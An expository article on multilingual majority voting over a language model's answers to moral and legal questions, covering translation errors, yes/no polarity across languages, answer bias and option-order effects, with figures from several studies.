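# Majority voting over answers in many languages for moral and legal questions

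## The problem and the method in outline

Multilingual voting gets a single answer from a large language model when its answers depend on the language of the question. An operator translates the question into several languages, puts every version to the same model, and keeps the most common answer. The model needs no retraining. Researchers have developed the technique mostly on mathematics and commonsense problems. The evidence for moral and legal questions is less direct, because nobody appears to have tested the vote on such questions against reference answers.

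Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 in seven languages whether a man named Rajesh should rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood while hiding that he eats meat at home. In most of the languages other than English, the model gave the opposite of its English answer.

In this case, the method starts with translation. The question was first written in English, the source language, and the researchers used Google's translation service to produce Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili versions. They then translated these back into English and checked by eye that the meaning had survived. The seven languages form the language set.

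Next comes the asking. The model had to choose between "he should", "he shouldn't" and "can't decide". Because a model may favour an option for its place in the list, the researchers used all six orders of the three options and ran each order five times, which gives thirty replies per language. (A cheaper version would ask once per language. The model may also write out its reasoning in a language other than that of the question, so the reasoning language is a separate choice.)

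The next step is to reduce each reply to a verdict, meaning the one fixed option that matches the model's final answer. For Rajesh, all thirty replies within each language agreed in English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The most common verdict accounted for twenty of the thirty replies in Hindi, nineteen in Russian and seventeen in Swahili.

The remaining step is to count the verdicts, which Agarwal and colleagues had no reason to do because they wanted to compare languages, not combine them. If at least four of the six translations went against English, they form a majority of the seven verdicts, and a multilingual vote returns a different verdict from the one an English speaker would have received. A weighted vote counts some languages more than others. For instance, it might give Swahili, where the model was close to evenly split, less weight than Spanish, where it always gave the same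 verdict.

### Voting within one language

The simplest alternative is single-language prompting, which means asking once, in one language. A more demanding alternative is the single-language vote, known as self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model write out its reasoning before answering. They drew forty such replies per question, with some randomness in the choice of words, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most frequent final answer. In symbols, given answers a₁ to aₘ, the method picks the a that equals the largest number of aᵢ. Cross-lingual self-consistent prompting applies the same count to answers reasoned in different languages.

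In one example from Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out the distance between the stops. When the model took the most likely word at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled replies calculated the distance in different ways and both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that sound lines of reasoning typically reach the same answer by different routes, while faulty ones go wrong in different places and end at different answers. The right answer can then be the most common one even if fewer than half of the replies are right.

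On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples. On the same problems, answers that more of the samples agreed on were more often correct.

When a question has only two possible verdicts, all the wrong replies agree with each other. Suppose a model gets a certain question right in 40% of its replies. If the question is a sum, and the other 60% of replies are spread over six wrong numbers at 10% each, the right answer wins once there are enough samples. If the question is whether an act is "wrong" or "not wrong", the whole 60% goes to the one incorrect verdict. With independent replies, adding votes then makes the result worse, and the chance of a correct majority falls from 40% with one vote to about 32% with five. If the model is instead right in 60% of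 its replies, the chance rises to about 68% with five votes. A two-option vote therefore amplifies whatever lean the model already has on that question. A third option such as "can't decide" weakens this effect slightly.

Wang and colleagues' results on two-answer tasks are consistent with this account, though they don't prove it. On StrategyQA, which asks yes/no questions of general knowledge and inference, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%, so it can work even when wrong answers can't scatter. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads-up after several flips, the much weaker UL2 model went from 50.4%, roughly the level of guessing, to 50.5%. These are 2022 models answering questions with known answers, so the size of the gains doesn't carry over to moral questions. The condition for success does carry over, which is that the model must favor the right answer more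 often than not.

A related problem arises in measuring a vote's potential. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classifies repeated sampling as "parallel scaling" and describes its success as depending on whether at least one collected answer is right and whether the rule for combining answers finds it. Oracle accuracy measures only the first condition, as the share of questions with at least one right answer among those collected. In mathematics, high oracle accuracy means that the model can find solutions. With two options it means much less, because whenever the languages disagree, one of the answers has to be right. A model that guessed at random in seven languages would score above 99%.

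In Rajesh's case, more samples in English would probably not have changed the verdict, because the English replies were unanimous across every order of the options. (The researchers had set the randomness of word choice to zero, so this isn't quite the test that Wang and colleagues would have run.) Changing the language did change the verdict. A multilingual vote relies on the hope that leanings that differ between languages are mostly errors and will partly cancel.

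### How the language effect came to light

Two 2024 studies by overlapping teams gave early measurements of the effect. Both compared GPT-4, ChatGPT and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. All three models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how people reason about morality. The respondent resolves a dilemma, then ranks the four most important of twelve considerations, which earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points in order. The P-score is the sum of points given to considerations of abstract principle, such as justice and individual rights. The team used nine dilemmas in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. They dropped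 Arabic because replies exceeded the length limit, and did not test Llama 2 in Hindi because there was not enough room in the prompt.

Some dilemmas produced no disagreement. For example, every model in every language favoured hiring a minority candidate in a prejudiced community. But all three models gave different answers in different languages when asked whether students should occupy a university building to protest against the Vietnam War. GPT-4's answers varied least across languages.

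The ethical-policies study, the source of the Rajesh case, included a second experiment in which each prompt stated a moral policy, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. The model had to resolve the dilemma strictly by that policy, which gives the question a reference answer even where people disagree about the underlying morality. Each model received 432 such prompts per language.

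| Language | GPT-4 verdicts matching the reference under a stated policy (Agarwal and colleagues) | GPT-4 P-score (Khandelwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 88.4% | 54.1 |
| Russian | 87.2% | 53.3 |
| Arabic | 79.4% | not measured |
| Swahili | 71.5% | 47.4 |
| Chinese | 69.9% | 49.4 |
| Hindi | 62.7% | 42.4 |

Both teams explain the gaps largely by how much text is available in each language for training models. Languages with a great deal of text are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. These labels aren't applied consistently. Khandelwal and colleagues class Hindi as medium-resource, while Agarwal and colleagues class it as low-resource. The ranking also doesn't follow the amount of text very closely, since Chinese, which has plenty, came out below Swahili on the policy task. Wider evidence is mixed. *Moral Reasoning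 Across Languages* (2025) reports generally better performance in high-resource languages across five models. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) covers 19 models and more than 100 languages and finds no significant inequality of this kind, but it measures closeness to human preferences about whom to spare in an accident, not whether models apply a stated rule correctly.

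The Russian results are the hardest to explain by weak language skills alone. GPT-4's P-score in Russian was close to its English one, yet its verdicts in Russian disagreed most with those in other languages. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the model may have absorbed values from Russian texts, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. Agarwal and colleagues also could not tell cultural differences from poor performance. The cause matters for majority voting, which may remove some of the disagreement if it is mostly error. If the disagreement reflects real differences in values, voting only picks the values that are most common in the language set.

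Later work confirms that the shift persists in newer models. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found it in 13 open-weight models. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) found it between English and Chinese, and reports a dilemma about a paternity test that drew opposite verdicts in the two languages. On average, though, the shift looks modest. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave up to 105 short moral stories to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in six languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same model's judgment of the same story differed by about 0.10 between two languages, compared with 0.15 between two different models in one language. A shift of that size will rarely overturn a clear verdict, but it can easily change a close one.

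### Accuracy, stability and agreement

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference label. Who set the label matters more in ethics than in arithmetic. In the policy experiment, an earlier research team supplied the reference resolutions and acknowledged that its members' similar ethnic backgrounds might have biased them.

Stability is how rarely the verdict changes when something irrelevant does: a new run, a different wording, or another language on the asker's side, with the substance held fixed. The usual measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for several raters judging the same items. The raters here are languages or repeated runs. For each question one takes the share of pairs of raters that agree. If seven languages split four to three, 18 of the 42 ordered pairs agree, or 43%. Averaging over all questions gives the observed agreement A. The agreement C to be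 expected by chance is the sum of the squared shares of each option among all verdicts. Then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

so that 1 means full agreement and 0 the level of chance.

Kappa corrects for chance because raw agreement overstates the consistency of a model that favours one answer. If a model answers "wrong" nine times out of ten regardless of the story, two languages will agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), which gives a kappa of 0. An observed agreement of 91% would give 0.5. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that always picks the same option and so scores 100% on exact matches. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models graded answers in many languages. GPT-4o had the highest kappa for yes/no judgments, 0.54, but was not always the most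 accurate grader.

Agreement across languages also depends on the subject. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which tested knowledge questions, found more agreement in science and mathematics than in culturally sensitive fields. Moral questions are presumably closer to the culturally sensitive fields, which is another reason not to assume that results from mathematics apply to them.

### Three aims for the vote

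People may want a multilingual vote to give a more accurate verdict, a more stable one, or the same one for every user. Discussions often conflate these goals, but a method may achieve one without the others.

Checking whether a majority vote is accurate requires a label for the correct answer. With two options, the vote matches that label only if the model leans towards it in most of the languages counted. Agreement between languages does not establish accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026), which also concerns models that grade answers, warns that a judge can be consistent and systematically wrong. For example, a program that replied "wrong" to every moral question would be perfectly consistent and would treat all users alike, but its answers would often be incorrect.

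If the problem is that the verdict changes from one run to the next, a majority vote over repeated runs in a single language may be enough. In Rajesh's case, this would have helped little in English, where the verdict did not vary, but it might have helped somewhat in Swahili.

Equal treatment across languages is a separate goal. Suppose a housing advice service has tenants who all live under the same law. Whether a landlord may keep a deposit shouldn't depend on whether the tenant asks in Spanish or English. A multilingual vote could help, but so could translating every question into English and asking once, which is cheaper and means every question is judged in the same language. The vote also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a question that starts in Spanish and one that starts in English reach Hindi through different translations. The model may give different verdicts on the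 two Hindi versions, which could change the result of a close vote.

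## Translating the question

A moral question put to a model has three parts to translate: the scenario, the instructions and the answer options. An error in any of them can change the verdict. The instructions set the standard for judging the scenario. In one task, for example, Farid and colleagues asked whether an act was "clearly" morally wrong. If a translator drops "clearly", more acts will count as wrong in that language, and the model will no longer be answering the same question as in the other languages. The answer options are easier to keep consistent because the model can reply with a number, but the meanings of 1 and 0 still have to be explained in each language. Farid and colleagues needed 48 sets of instructions for eight tasks in six languages.

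The translator can be the model itself, a separate translation system or a person. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) had models translate English mathematics problems into other languages and then solve every version. They wanted to avoid an outside translator that might bring in knowledge the model lacked. They admit that self-translation is noisy, but found that a majority vote over many samples removes much of the effect. This is less reassuring for moral questions with two options, where all wrong answers are the same. A model that is weak in Swahili will also write a poor Swahili question and then have to read it.

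Separate translation systems are more common in research on moral questions. Farid and colleagues compared Google Translate, Meta's translation model SeamlessM4T and several Llama models on a sample of their data. Native speakers checked whether the translations preserved the scenario and the action to be judged, and mostly preferred SeamlessM4T. It is impractical for people to translate every question for a service that constantly receives new ones. But the instructions and answer options stay the same, so a person can translate those once and leave only the scenarios to a machine.

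### How a translation error becomes a vote

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of errors in translated test questions. In a Danish version of a law question, a 200-acre plot later becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. A Slovenian translation turns "without resolve" into "with decision", which reverses the meaning. In an Estonian mathematics problem, workers hired to play Santa's elves become ghosts or goblins. The last error probably does little harm, since the answer depends on the number of workers, not on the role they play. It is harder to know in advance which mistranslated details are harmless in a moral question.

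If a question is mistranslated, the model may reason well and answer the translated version correctly, but because it doesn't see the original, its verdict is on a different question. The majority vote still counts that verdict like any other.

A majority vote can still be correct when translation errors flip a few verdicts. Suppose a model would answer correctly in all seven languages if every translation were faithful, and each of the six translations independently has a 10% chance of an error that flips the verdict. The English original supplies one correct vote, so the majority is wrong only if at least four of the other verdicts flip, which would happen about once in 800 questions. A narrower margin gives less protection. If faithful translations would have split the verdicts four to three, one flip from the larger side is enough to reverse the result.

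Ambiguity in the source text is a different problem because the errors it causes are not independent across languages. Suppose the question about Rajesh says only that he would "hide" his diet from his neighbours. That could mean lying when they ask or keeping quiet, and someone might condemn the first but not the second. A faithful translation carries the ambiguity into every language. If the model or the translation system uses the unintended reading each time, all seven verdicts will be wrong. If this happens on 10% of questions, the vote fails on those questions however many languages the operator adds.

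Translators must also sometimes specify a detail that the original leaves open. *Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) includes a dilemma about a teenager whose younger sibling lies about finishing homework. The usual words for "sibling" in Spanish, Hindi and Chinese specify a brother or a sister. A system that defaults to "brother" adds the same invented detail to each of these translations.

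It makes sense to correct the source text before translating it. A second model checked Agarwal and Choudhury's 12,000 machine-written English dilemmas and proposed edits to 4,055 of them. Some edits fixed formatting, while others corrected labels or made the conflict between values clearer. Without these corrections, the faults would have carried over into the Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese versions.

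### Checking the translation

The usual check is back-translation into the source language, as in the Rajesh study. The wording will nearly always differ from the original. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) used translation into German and back to paraphrase 62 English political statements, and 53 returned with different wording. A checker has to decide which differences matter, and can also miss an error if the system wrongly pairs the same two words in both directions, because the back-translation then restores the original word.

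Native readers can catch such errors, but their time is expensive, so researchers usually have them check only a sample. Agarwal and Choudhury translated their dilemmas with Google Translate and checked a small sample by back-translation and with native speakers. They say they are not claiming that the translated dilemmas have the same moral meaning in different cultures.

Automatic similarity scores cover more text but are less sensitive. A program called LaBSE turns sentences from many languages into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Farid and colleagues applied it to random samples of ten scenarios and found that translations of the same scenario got similar lists, separate from those of the other scenarios. This shows that the translations described the same events, but it's weak evidence that each one kept the detail that decides the verdict,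 because a sentence that has lost a "not" still mostly resembles the original.

An operator can also commission a second, independent translation and ask the model both versions of the question. If the verdict changes, the wording matters in that case. However, two translations of the same ambiguous sentence may agree, so this check doesn't help with faults in the source.

### Does translation explain the divergence?

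If bad translations cause most of the disagreement between languages, a better translator would be a simpler remedy than a vote. Farid and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on moral questions. They tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models have 2 to 70 billion parameters and come from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

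The researchers used four collections of questions. MoralExceptQA has 148 English scenarios about breaking a rule, each labelled by whether most people surveyed found the exception acceptable. ETHICS has more than 130,000 English examples on commonsense morality, duty, justice, well-being and virtue. CMoralEval was originally in Chinese, with Chinese labels, and they used a sample of 6,072 items. They translated these three collections into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, was the control. They say its scenarios and human judgments were native to each language, so neither needed translation. They used 194 items per language.

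The scores are weighted F1, averaged over the 13 models, and run from 0 to 1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with the share of cases requiring that answer that it got right. Guessing on a two-option question scores around 0.5.

| Language | MoralExceptQA (English origin) | ETHICS, commonsense (English origin) | CMoralEval (Chinese origin) | UniMoral (native) |
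|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

English also came first on the other four parts of ETHICS. That could be because the English versions needed no translation and English speakers had supplied the labels. But Chinese had no similar advantage on the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval. Farid and colleagues rank Russian first there, although English does equally well in their scores for individual models. Most of the CMoralEval scores are so close to guessing that the order means little.

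Verdicts on the same item often differed between languages. On the English-origin questions, the English verdicts differed from the Spanish on 18% of items, from the Russian on 20% and from the Chinese on 21%, and those were the three languages whose verdicts were closest to the English ones.

In one of their examples, someone stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer was taking a break after overworking herself. The model accepted this as a valid excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, rejected it in Arabic, and gave no readable verdict in Hindi. A majority vote would have given the correct verdict, four to one. But the explanations are odd. In Arabic, the model objected that the trainer could no longer train effectively, and in Russian it reached the correct verdict but also suggested that she was inefficient. The translations may not have conveyed "overworking herself"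 clearly, or the model may have misread a good translation, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

The native control is more informative, because the gaps should have shrunk on UniMoral if translation were the main cause. Instead, they were slightly larger than on MoralExceptQA. English led Spanish by 0.12 rather than 0.11, and led Hindi by 0.43 rather than 0.40. Farid and colleagues conclude that translation can't be the main explanation, and on this evidence that seems right.

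The control doesn't show that translation is harmless, however. The instructions still had to exist in six languages. And if the scenarios differ from one language to another, some sets may simply be harder. (The researchers also report that English, Spanish and Russian disagreed on only 9 to 13% of UniMoral items, but this comparison is meaningful only if the items match.)

The control also doesn't show that the languages carry different moral views. Many of the low scores look more like failures to do the task. The largest Gemma model scored 0.13 on UniMoral in both Arabic and Hindi, far below chance, which could happen if it nearly always chose the same option or if many of its replies were unreadable. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.90 in Arabic and 0.79 in Hindi, both higher than its 0.77 in English. Some of the models, such as OLMo, were trained mostly on English.

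Farid and colleagues looked for cultural differences in other ways and found few. They had a second model classify the explanations written by the best performer, Qwen3.5-27B. Reasoning from consequences was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was. On UniMoral, how much the human respondents cared about preventing harm did not predict the models' choices in any language. The team also traced OLMo's replies to its training data. Only about 3% of the words in its English replies exactly matched the retrieved training text, so the model wasn't simply repeating moral opinions it had read in each language. A model's verdict in Hindi is therefore poor evidence of what Hindi speakers think.

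### Changing the translator

Levy Yeyati and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the translation. They studied political ideology, so there were no right answers. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, responded to the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score. Each model completed it four times in English, Spanish and French. The researchers sent every statement separately so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones.

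GPT-3.5, now an old model, shifted the most. Its economic score was −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French (lower scores are more left-wing). Other models moved in the opposite direction or hardly at all.

The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with fresh translations from DeepL, a commercial translation system. The wording changed in 55 of the 62 Spanish statements, but the pattern of shifts barely changed. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of statements, 12 kept their direction and again did not depend on only a few statements. For the shifts between English and Spanish, the correlation between the two versions was 0.94 on the economic scale and 0.96 on the social one.

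They also checked the official Spanish translation for changes of meaning before looking at any responses. They flagged ten statements, 16% of the questionnaire, which accounted for 17% of the total movement on the economic scale and 22% on the social scale. The flagged statements therefore moved the scores only a little more than the average statement did.

Individual results were less stable. The new translations reversed the sign of the difference between Qwen-2.5's Spanish and French economic scores. In the paraphrased questionnaires, GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and Spanish fell from 2.1 points to roughly zero. Even within English, rewording moved four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points, although the researchers collected those answers in separate sessions and don't attribute the difference to wording alone. They don't claim to have isolated the effect of language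 either. This suggests that better translation will not remove the general disagreement between languages in a multilingual vote, but may well change the verdict on a close question.

### Does moral content survive?

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, studied a narrower question on a much larger scale. He had Claude Sonnet translate about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish. People had already labelled the posts for five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He then trained simple classifiers to detect each theme in the English and Polish versions. If translation destroyed the moral content, the Polish classifiers should have done much worse than the English ones.

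In Skórski's test, the classifiers did only slightly worse in Polish than in English. He measured this with AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random post with the theme above a random post without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For care on Reddit, the score was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Authority had the largest overall loss on Reddit, from 0.801 to 0.785. Skórski attributes this to cultural differences in how Poles express authority. That explanation does not fit the design well, because the Polish text was translated from English posts and kept their original labels.

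Claude Sonnet also graded about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts. It found no problem in 94.6%, minor faults in 3.9%, and serious errors such as reversed meanings or untranslated passages in 1.5%. Skórski reports that a human validated the scores, but a model may still overlook its own mistakes. If the 1.5% rate of serious errors held for six languages and the errors were independent, about one question in eleven would have at least one seriously faulty translation, but four for the same question would be extremely rare.

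The study doesn't test verdicts. A classifier can tell that a post is about harm even if the translation makes the harm sound worse. In one post, the writer asks whether he was wrong to sleep with a woman in order to break up a couple, and the Polish version uses a much coarser verb for sex. The theme is the same, but a model might well judge him more harshly.

### Legal terms without an equivalent

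Legal terms can also be hard to translate because a term may refer to a rule that exists in one legal system and not in another. In English contract law, for example, the rule of "consideration" means that a promise made outside a formal deed is binding only if the other side gives or promises something in return. Suppose an aunt promises in a letter to give her nephew £5,000 and he offers nothing for it. If a model is asked whether the promise meets the requirement of consideration, the correct answer under English law is no.

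Spanish law has no exact counterpart to the common-law requirement of consideration. A translator might choose *causa*, which Spanish law requires of every contract, but in a gift the giver's generosity is enough to count as *causa*. A model given that translation could reasonably answer that a promise of a gift meets the requirement, which would flip the Spanish vote. The word *contraprestación*, meaning something given in return, would have preserved the question's meaning.

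French and Italian have cognates of *causa*, so this mistake might occur more than once in a language set with several Romance languages. The operator can reduce the risk by naming the legal system in every version of the question and describing the rule in ordinary words next to the term. Where a law is equally authoritative in several languages, the operator can take the wording from the official versions.

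Existing measurements of legal translation errors don't show how the errors affect a model's verdict. *Towards English* (2026) examines translation from English into Mizo, a language of northeast India, by a specially trained system. The system made the same choice as the professional translator in 65.2% of 230 passages with legal terms. Most of the mismatches were mild, typically an English word left in place where the translator had used a Mizo one. In five passages the system changed the legal meaning, and in one of these it translated "accused" as a word for "troublemaker". If a question about whether the accused should stay in custody until trial were mistranslated this way, its wording would already suggest that he had done something wrong.

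Translation error rates are also likely to differ between languages. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites an evaluation of the European Commission's translation system in the EU's 24 official languages, which found that the handling of legal terms varied greatly between language pairs. It also notes that language models can produce fluent sentences that are legally wrong, which makes the errors harder to spot. *TransLaw* (2025), which concerns Hong Kong judgments, describes an earlier test on Swiss law in which models chose unsuitable legal words and invented terms. A native reader without legal training could easily approve such a text, so someone who knows both legal systems needs to check a translated legal question.

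## Reading a comparable verdict in each language

Counting "yes" answers across languages makes sense only if "yes" records the same judgment in every language. Often it doesn't, even when the translations are perfect. Languages differ in how they use "yes" and "no" to answer a negative question. Models also tend to favor certain answers, such as "no" or the second option in a list, and the strength of this tendency varies with the language.

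Huang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this on moral questions, collecting 1.1 million replies from their eight models. They used up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French. Of the 105, 85 came from a published collection with human ratings of wrongness, and the team wrote the other 20.

The models answered several versions of a question about each story. One plain question was "Was what Finn did wrong?", and its negative form was "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". Other versions offered both terms ("wrong or right?") or ended in "or not?". Every question also had a counterpart with the opposite term, such as "right" instead of "wrong". Depending on the version, the models replied with a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a single letter that stood for a full statement.

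The researchers then classified many of the replies in two ways. A fixed rule assigned a verdict from the opening word, and Claude Sonnet 5, also one of the eight models tested, read the whole sentence and recorded the judgment it expressed.

### When yes and no change places

Each story's score, for a given model and language, was the share of clear replies that expressed a particular judgment, such as that the act was wrong. Huang and colleagues compared two sets of scores by their correlation, r, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly from story to story and around 0 if they are unrelated. Each comparison produced 48 correlations, one for each of the eight models in each of the six languages, and the figures here are medians.

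After a plain question, scoring replies by their opening yes or no gave almost the same results as scoring the full sentence (r = 0.99). After a negative question, the correlation fell to 0.67. The full sentences were still reliable, since their scores correlated at 0.94 with scores from replies the model could word freely. Those freely worded replies also correlated at 0.94 with freely worded replies to plain questions. The models therefore made much the same judgments after both kinds of question, but after a negative one, the opening yes or no was no longer a reliable way to read them.

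The opening word contradicted the sentence in 3% of individual replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. When stronger models reread a sample of the contradictory replies to negative questions, their verdicts matched the sentence in 93 to 96% of cases. The opening words' average correlation with the published human ratings of wrongness in English also dropped, from 0.60 for plain questions to 0.25 for negative ones, while that of the free sentences stayed at 0.63.

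This happens because "yes" can mean two things after a negative question. It can affirm the term in the question ("yes, it was wrong") or confirm the negative ("yes, it wasn't wrong"). Linguists usually place English in the first group and Japanese in the second, while German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for rejecting a negative. The models' replies didn't divide so neatly. The table shows how often they followed the usual English pattern, in which "yes" after "Wasn't it wrong?" means it was wrong and "no" means it wasn't. In the last column, the same pattern is "yes" for agreeing and "no" for not agreeing.

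| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not agree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| French | 97% | 91% | 78% |
| German | 97% | 58% | 59% |
| Japanese | 80% | no matching question | 42% |
| Korean | 77% | 41% | 42% |
| Chinese | 96% | 21% | 47% |

A model might judge in both English and Chinese that Finn acted wrongly. It answers the English question "Wasn't it wrong?" with "Yes, it was wrong". It answers the Chinese equivalent with "No, it was wrong", following the more common Chinese pattern, in which "no" rejects the suggestion that the act wasn't wrong. A program that reads only the first word records one vote for "wrong" and one for "not wrong", so two identical judgments cancel out. The program can also record agreement when the judgments differ. If the English reply had been "No, it wasn't wrong", both replies would have started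 with "no" and the program would have recorded a unanimous "not wrong".

A larger language set doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model judges an act wrong in all five languages with a figure in the middle column, and each reply uses yes and no in the English way with the probability shown. If the replies are independent, the program will turn this unanimous judgment into a majority for "not wrong" about one time in four. (The percentages average over replies that call the act wrong and replies that don't, so this is only a rough illustration.)

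An operator who writes the questions can avoid negative ones. But users may well type "Shouldn't my landlord return the deposit?", and the operator then needs to remove the negative before translating the question.

### The preference for "no"

Plain questions still leave a preference for "no". Huang and colleagues separated it from the judgment by comparing opposite wordings. Let p be the share of clear replies calling the act wrong when the question asks "Was it wrong?", and q the share calling it wrong when the question asks "Was it right?". Then

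judgment = (p + q) / 2  and  bias = (p − q) / 2

A model with no preference for either word gives the same share both times, so its bias is 0. The bias averaged −0.11 and was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language. Qwen had the strongest preference for "no", at −0.19, and the two GPT models had among the weakest, at −0.05.

A bias of −0.11 is enough to reverse a close verdict. If the balanced judgment is 0.55, the model calls the act wrong in 44% of replies to "Was it wrong?" and in 66% of replies to "Was it right?". Asking both questions in each language will correct this, but adding languages won't, because the bias is in the same direction in all of them.

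*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar preference for "no" in an earlier generation of models. In English, the models gave 31 to 203% more answers equivalent to "no" when the options were yes and no instead of the neutral A and B. The preference didn't depend on whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

### Labelled statements and their order

Answering with a letter that stands for a complete statement avoids the ambiguity of yes and no. In one example from Huang and colleagues, Z stands for "I oppose what Elsa did" and W for "I support what Elsa did". Scores from such letters correlated with scores from free-sentence answers at 0.92 after plain questions and 0.91 after negative ones. After plain questions, though, the two sets of scores still differed by about 0.10 per story, which could change the verdict in a close case.

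The order of the statements also matters. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested this in *Polyglots or Multitudes?* using 24 opinion questions from the European Values Study, an international survey that already had human translations in eight languages. Each question had five options, mostly running from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The researchers tried all 120 possible orders of the options, used either letters or numbers as labels, and varied the character at the end of the prompt. Across the eight languages, this made 5,760 versions of each question.

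The researchers concentrated on the seven most consistent of more than thirty open-weight models. Even the most consistent, Llama-3.1-70B, gave its most common answer in only 59% of versions on average, or 77% when they merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree.

Labat and colleagues measured how far knowing the language or the order reduced uncertainty about the merged answer. The unit is the bit, and the maximum with three possible answers is about 1.58 bits. Language accounted for 0.19 to 0.35 bits, depending on the model, and order for 0.21 to 0.26. The choice between letters and numbers accounted for less than 0.02. These figures flatter order a little, because there are 120 orders and only eight languages. After a correction for this, language was the more informative of the two in all seven models. Even so, an operator who uses a single order in each language could easily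 mistake an effect of the order for an effect of the language. (The models are fairly old, and the researchers read their answers from the probability of the first symbol instead of from written replies.)

Testing for order effects in English alone isn't enough. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which measures task performance rather than moral judgment, reports stronger effects outside English even for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. One Qwen model's performance barely varied with position in English but varied noticeably in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

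*GYROval* (2026) argues that shuffling the options is the only workable remedy when a company hosts the model and returns only text. Neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. The paper also cites a study of 43 models that favoured the letter A even when the order of the options was random. The letter assigned to each statement should therefore vary as well.

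Huang and colleagues found that models favoured whichever statement contained the term used in the question, a bias that shuffling does not remove. Replacing "wrong?" with "right?" produced a large change in the letter scores in 27% of comparisons, against 8% for free sentences. Even within a single language, when the same model judged the same stories with a different pair of terms, such as "oppose" and "support" instead of "wrong" and "right", the letter scores correlated at only 0.82. If the German question uses the equivalent of "wrong" and the Japanese one the equivalent of "oppose", some of the disagreement may come from the terms.

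### Extracting a verdict from free text

Answers written as free sentences are less sensitive to the wording of the question, but a person or a program has to read each one to find the verdict. A keyword search can fail in one language while working in the others. Japanese puts the negation after the verb, so Huang and colleagues' original rule found *hantai*, "oppose", in *hantai shimasen*, "I do not oppose", and recorded the opposite verdict. After they extended the rule to handle this, its disagreement with the whole-sentence reading fell from 12.5% to 1.2% for plain questions in Japanese.

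A language model can read whole sentences more flexibly. Native readers of English, Chinese, German and Japanese checked 400 of Claude Sonnet 5's readings, agreed with 95.5% of them, and never recorded the opposite verdict. In all 18 disagreements, Claude had classed the reply as taking both sides or adding conditions, when typically it had taken a side with a reservation. Nobody checked the Korean or French replies in this way. Claude also makes mistakes, and in the rare conflicts after plain questions, stronger models accepted its reading only about half the time.

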